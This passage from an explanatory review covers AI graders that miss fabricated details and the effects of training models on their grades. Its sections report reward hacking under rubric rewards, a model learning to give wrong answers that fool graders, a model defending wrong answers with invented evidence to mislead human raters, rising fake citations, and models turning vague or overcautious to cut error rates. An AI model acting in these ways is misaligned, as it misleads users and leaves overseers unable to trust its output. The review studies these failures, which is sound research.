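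Batch size alone is unlikely to explain the collapse, although Parekh and colleagues attribute it to scale. In the batch of seven papers, 15 of 21 findings were correct, compared with 4 of 144 across six batches of eight. The researchers gave Gemini links instead of the text and acknowledge that it may have failed to open the papers. They tested one model once, so a repeat with the text included could give a very different result.

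The planted changes weren't fabrications in the sense used here, and the study doesn't measure false alarms on clean papers. But it shows that a detailed complaint can be fabricated too. A simple text search would have exposed these fabricated complaints, since each was a claim that a particular phrase appeared in a particular document. Developers can automate that search and reject any complaint whose quoted words aren't in the document.

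### A "cannot verify" verdict

When a grader has only Network Rail's history to check against, "cannot verify" is the correct verdict for both Geddie and the *Dolphin*. A grader limited to "true" and "false" has to guess about each. Adding "cannot verify" doesn't help the grader tell the two apart, but it lets the grader separate them from the year 1893, which the history contradicts, and lets the user see which claims need more evidence.

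Graders that can answer "conflicting" or "not enough evidence" don't always do so when they should. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four recent models claims with evidence that people had collected. The models could answer "supported", "refuted", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". On 35 claims that the answer key marked as lacking evidence, they chose "supported" or "refuted" between 9% and 29% of the time. On 150 claims with conflicting evidence, they did so between 21% and 48% of the time.

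The models could often recognise that the evidence conflicted. Xu asked them in a new conversation whether it pointed both ways and required quotations from each side. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had earlier chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. The other two models failed Xu's checks for whether the question worked reliably. Recognising a problem didn't ensure the right verdict, as with the graders that mentioned an error but still gave a high score.

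Detailed instructions greatly improved how the models handled conflicting cases. Xu's prompt explained when to answer "conflicting" and gave three examples. When the prompt only named the four options, the models chose a side in 59% to 64% of the conflicting cases. The paper contradicts itself on whether the detailed prompt also produced more false "conflicting" verdicts.

Graders can also choose the third option, "not enough information", too often. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, 8% to 38% of the claims that the answer key marked as supported or refuted ended up with this verdict, depending on the grader. Most of these verdicts came from the graders themselves, not from the rules that checked them. Some may have been justified, because the researchers didn't confirm that these graders had all the evidence they needed.

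The developer then has to decide what to do with the claims a grader can't verify. Keeping them all would let Geddie reach the user, while deleting them all would remove the *Dolphin* along with Geddie. Half credit for "uncertain", as in HaluCheck, doesn't reflect either outcome.

The best choice depends on how many of these claims are invented and how much harm each mistake does. Suppose that one in ten is invented, and that deleting a true detail does 1 unit of harm while letting an invention through does 5. Keeping a claim then has an expected harm of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and deleting it 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so keeping it is better, perhaps with a warning. If an invention does 20 units of harm, as it might for a drug dose, the expected harm of keeping the claim rises to 2 and deletion is better. Paying someone to check makes sense only if the expense is smaller than the expected harm of the better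 option and the check is likely to settle the matter. Checking a detail about a pair of gloves in 1890 probably wouldn't meet both conditions.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) uses a cautious version of this approach to check whether web pages support a model's citations. A program first settles whatever it can by matching text, and an AI grader handles the rest. The grader can approve a citation but not reject one, and its approval counts only if the program finds the grader's supporting quotation on the page. A person reviews the cases the grader can't approve this way, which takes time but means that true but obscure details aren't automatically marked wrong when no support is found.

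## What happens when models are trained on these grades?

If a grader misses a fabrication when a developer tests a model, the model's score is too high, and if the developer also trains the model on the grades, such misses affect what it learns to write. Typically, the model writes several answers to a question, the grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A kind of fabrication that never lowers the score can therefore persist, and it can become more common if it tends to come with something that raises the score, such as extra detail.

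Suppose the grader uses a rubric, a checklist written for one question, and the reward is the share of items that the answer covers. For the Forth Bridge question, the items might be the date, the Prince and the last rivet. The answer with the wrong year would lose a point, so training would discourage that mistake. Training wouldn't discourage inventing a riveter, because the answer with the made-up Alexander Geddie would still get full marks.

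*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a medical model trained on rubric scores. Leading graders preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. In what researchers call reward hacking, training had raised the score but worsened some qualities the rubric didn't list, such as factual precision and conciseness.

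In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) added a second part to the reward, which measures the share of sentences that are both factually correct and needed for some rubric item. On one set of medical questions, a grader without the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 68.0% of the time, compared with 10.6% under the ordinary rubric reward. Greater accuracy may not explain all of the difference, because the new reward also made answers much shorter. The new reward would probably also discourage the sentence about the launch *Dolphin*, which is true but not on the checklist.

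### Wrong answers that pass more often

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen3 model on its own grades. The model answered school mathematics questions and then judged its answers without seeing a solution. Training made the accepted answers more likely than the rejected ones. An answer key that was not used in training showed how many answers were right.

The pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. Zhou also had a frozen copy of the original grader judge the answers, so any change in its verdicts had to come from the answers. On a sample of 128 questions, the frozen copy accepted 65% of the wrong answers produced before training and 89% of those produced after.

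The new wrong answers also fooled graders that had no role in the training. These figures follow from the published acceptance rates for one of three training runs:

| Grader | Wrong answers caught, before → after | Correct answers flagged, before → after | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (used in training) | 35% → 9% | 4% → 4% | 0.66 → 0.53 |
| Qwen3 14B | 43% → 23% | 5% → 7% | 0.69 → 0.58 |
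| Gemma 3 12B | 24% → 8% | 3% → 3% | 0.60 → 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% → 43% | 25% → 35% | 0.64 → 0.54 |
| Qwen3 4B, Gemma and Llama together; any can reject | 56% → 45% | 25% → 36% | 0.66 → 0.54 |

As a control, Zhou repeated the training but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and the gap between the pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 0.01. The inflated pass rate therefore came from rewarding the grader's verdicts, not from the training method.

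The possible damage depends on how often the model is wrong. If *a* is its accuracy, then

pass rate − *a* = (1 − *a*) × share of wrong answers accepted − *a* × share of correct answers rejected

so the gap can't exceed 1 − *a*. Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by making the model answer without reasoning first, which left room for a gap of 0.74. In a test where the model could reason, accuracy started at 0.84 and the gap after training was only 0.09. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the model started at 0.89 and the pass rate didn't outgrow accuracy at all. The effect also varied by chance, since it appeared in only three of five runs with a Gemma model.

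These were wrong answers to arithmetic problems, so the result applies to fabricated details only by analogy. Zhou's remedy is to have the grader solve each problem itself. When the grader had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute. Training on verdicts from a grader that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer also prevented the inflation. This works because the grader can solve 93% of the problems. The remedy is harder to apply to fabrications because the grader can't work out who lent the Prince a pair of gloves. If it rejected every detail missing from its own account of the day, it would also reject true ones, such as the *Dolphin*.

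Training could also change what kinds of details a model fabricates. Blind graders seem most likely to flag unfamiliar names, so a model trained on their grades might learn to leave out Geddie's name and keep the gloves. This is speculation, because Zhou's experiment included no fabricated details.

### When people are the graders

An earlier experiment in which a model misled human graders did involve fabrication. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama 2 model to answer questions about a long story and argue for its answers. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that a second model, trained on human judgements, predicts people will like. People given three minutes per question accepted 65.1% of the model's wrong answers after training, up from 41.0% before, although the model was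 hardly any more accurate. It had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and described serious problems. The reward model never saw the story, so it was in effect a blind grader. The model being trained saw so little of the story that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from the part it saw.

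A repeat of one of the three experiments used a newer Llama model, the full story, and a check on whether each quotation was real. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. With the newer model but the story shortened again, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but the reward hacking didn't return. The missing text explains why the model learned so little, but it may not be the only cause of the original result. The test with human graders wasn't repeated.

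In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team writes that it withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. That situation is reasonable to study, but the experiment is more a warning about graders without sources than about human feedback in general.

### Fake citations before and after training

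*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* provides more direct evidence on fabrication by comparing open models at four stages of training, starting with base models, which have only learned to continue text. For questions about real but obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the final stage. Many of the labels came from a search-based grader that tended to mark real citations as fabricated.

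Most of the increase came before the models had any training on preferences. Across all questions, the odds of a fabricated citation rose to 10 times the base level after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. They rose to 17 times the base level after preference training and stayed there after the final stage. Base models also cited very little, and an answer with no citations can't contain a fake one. The base version of OLMo 2 gave a citation in 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for the final version.

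The study's main prediction about training failed. If training rewards fabrication, the increase should have been steepest for obscure works, where a model is most likely to make something up. In the original 12 models, the increase was about as steep for well-known works. In an expanded set of 15, the estimated increase was slightly steeper for well-known works. The first comparison had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, and the second had an 83% chance.

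The prompt had a much clearer effect. In models trained beyond the base stage, asking for at least two citations raised the share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34% to 74%. Asking for an equally long answer without mentioning sources produced a share of 45%, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. But the models may simply have been following the instruction to cite something.

The study also trained a simple preference model on the surface features of citations, without labels showing which ones were real. It scored the final version of OLMo 2 above the base version in 86% of pairs. This advantage almost disappeared when both answers had the same number of citations, so the model was mainly rewarding more citations. A reward like this could encourage fake citations, but the study doesn't show that the developers' actual rewards did. Showing that would require an experiment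 that changes the reward during training.

### Training on factuality labels

Developers can instead try to penalise fabrication directly. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* starts with about 80,000 pairs of answers in which one is already marked as preferred. GPT-4o mini labels each answer factual or hallucinated, using the "extremely strict" prompt that tells it to fail any unverifiable statement. A model also adds two or three subtle errors to some correct answers, creating more pairs with one good and one bad answer. If the preferred answer in a pair is hallucinated and the other is factual, the method switches the preference to the factual one.

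The final set has 45,000 pairs, of which 20,000 contrast a factual answer with a hallucinated one. For these pairs, training minimises

loss = −log σ(β × (*m* − λ))

where σ is the logistic function, β is a scaling constant, and *m* measures how far training has shifted the model towards the better answer and away from the worse one. Ordinary preference training uses λ = 0. Here λ is 100, so the loss stays high until the model favours the factual answer by a much wider margin.

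The table gives the reported hallucination rates for four of the seven models:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary preference training | With factuality labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary preference training raised the rate in five of the seven models, as we would expect if people or graders often prefer confident wrong answers. Training with factuality labels lowered the rate in every model except Gemma 2 2B.

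However, GPT-4o mini also did the final scoring, again without a source. Its prompt this time was lenient, and an answer counted as hallucinated only if it scored below 5 out of 10. The Forth Bridge answer that mentions Geddie could easily score 8 as "mostly correct", so a model could add a detail like this to every answer and still have a hallucination rate of zero. GPT-4o mini's scores correlated at 0.8 with human ratings on a sample, but this doesn't show that it notices single invented details.

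The strict labels have the opposite weakness. If GPT-4o mini gives failing grades to answers like the *Dolphin* one, training teaches the model to avoid obscure facts as well as invented ones.

Results on outside questions were mixed. On AlpacaEval, a general set of instructions, Qwen3 8B's hallucination rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.5%. The TruthfulQA result is better evidence of a real gain because the test has an answer key and a model can't improve its score by being vague. But choosing a true answer over a false one doesn't show whether a model invents details when it writes freely.

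### More accurate or just vaguer?

A model can reduce its hallucination rate by saying less. The paper describes the trained model's written answers to TruthfulQA as "more cautious, concise". Refusals can also help. In one of the paper's examples, a refusal to explain how to break encryption scored 9 for factuality, while an answer that complied scored 1, mainly for promoting something illegal. The labelling prompt fails vague answers, which should discourage vagueness, but we can't tell from the hallucination rate alone whether it did.

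*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models trained to avoid errors often learned to give very short or uninformative answers.

To distinguish accuracy from vagueness, we need to know how many true claims the model still makes. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, counted supported and unsupported claims with VERISCORE, the search-based method that treats claims it can't confirm as unsupported. They also had GPT-4o compare each answer with one from the original model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows averages over six sets of questions:

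| What the reward included | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Share of claims supported | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| The same, plus the number of supported claims | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Share supported, plus overall quality and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

Unsupported claims fell by about half, while supported ones rose. Both counts would have fallen if the model had only become vaguer. The model did lose detail at an earlier stage of the same project. After it was fine-tuned on its own most accurate answers, the share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but there were only 17.5 supported claims per answer.

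The last column shows that a model can also avoid errors by making supported claims that hardly answer the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one model in an early experiment wrote that he was an immigration lawyer and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for quality and relevance largely solved this problem.

Chen and colleagues used different models for grading in training and in the final test, so their model is less likely to have merely learned one grader's weaknesses. But both stages relied on the same kind of search, and no people checked the results. The model may have replaced obscure true claims with well-known ones that are easier to find.

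A better test would use the same questions before and after training and count contradicted claims, unsupported claims, supported claims and refusals separately. It would also include obscure facts that the model gave correctly before training. If a model's answer included the *Dolphin* before training but omits it afterwards, the model has become more cautious, even if it has also stopped inventing people like Geddie.
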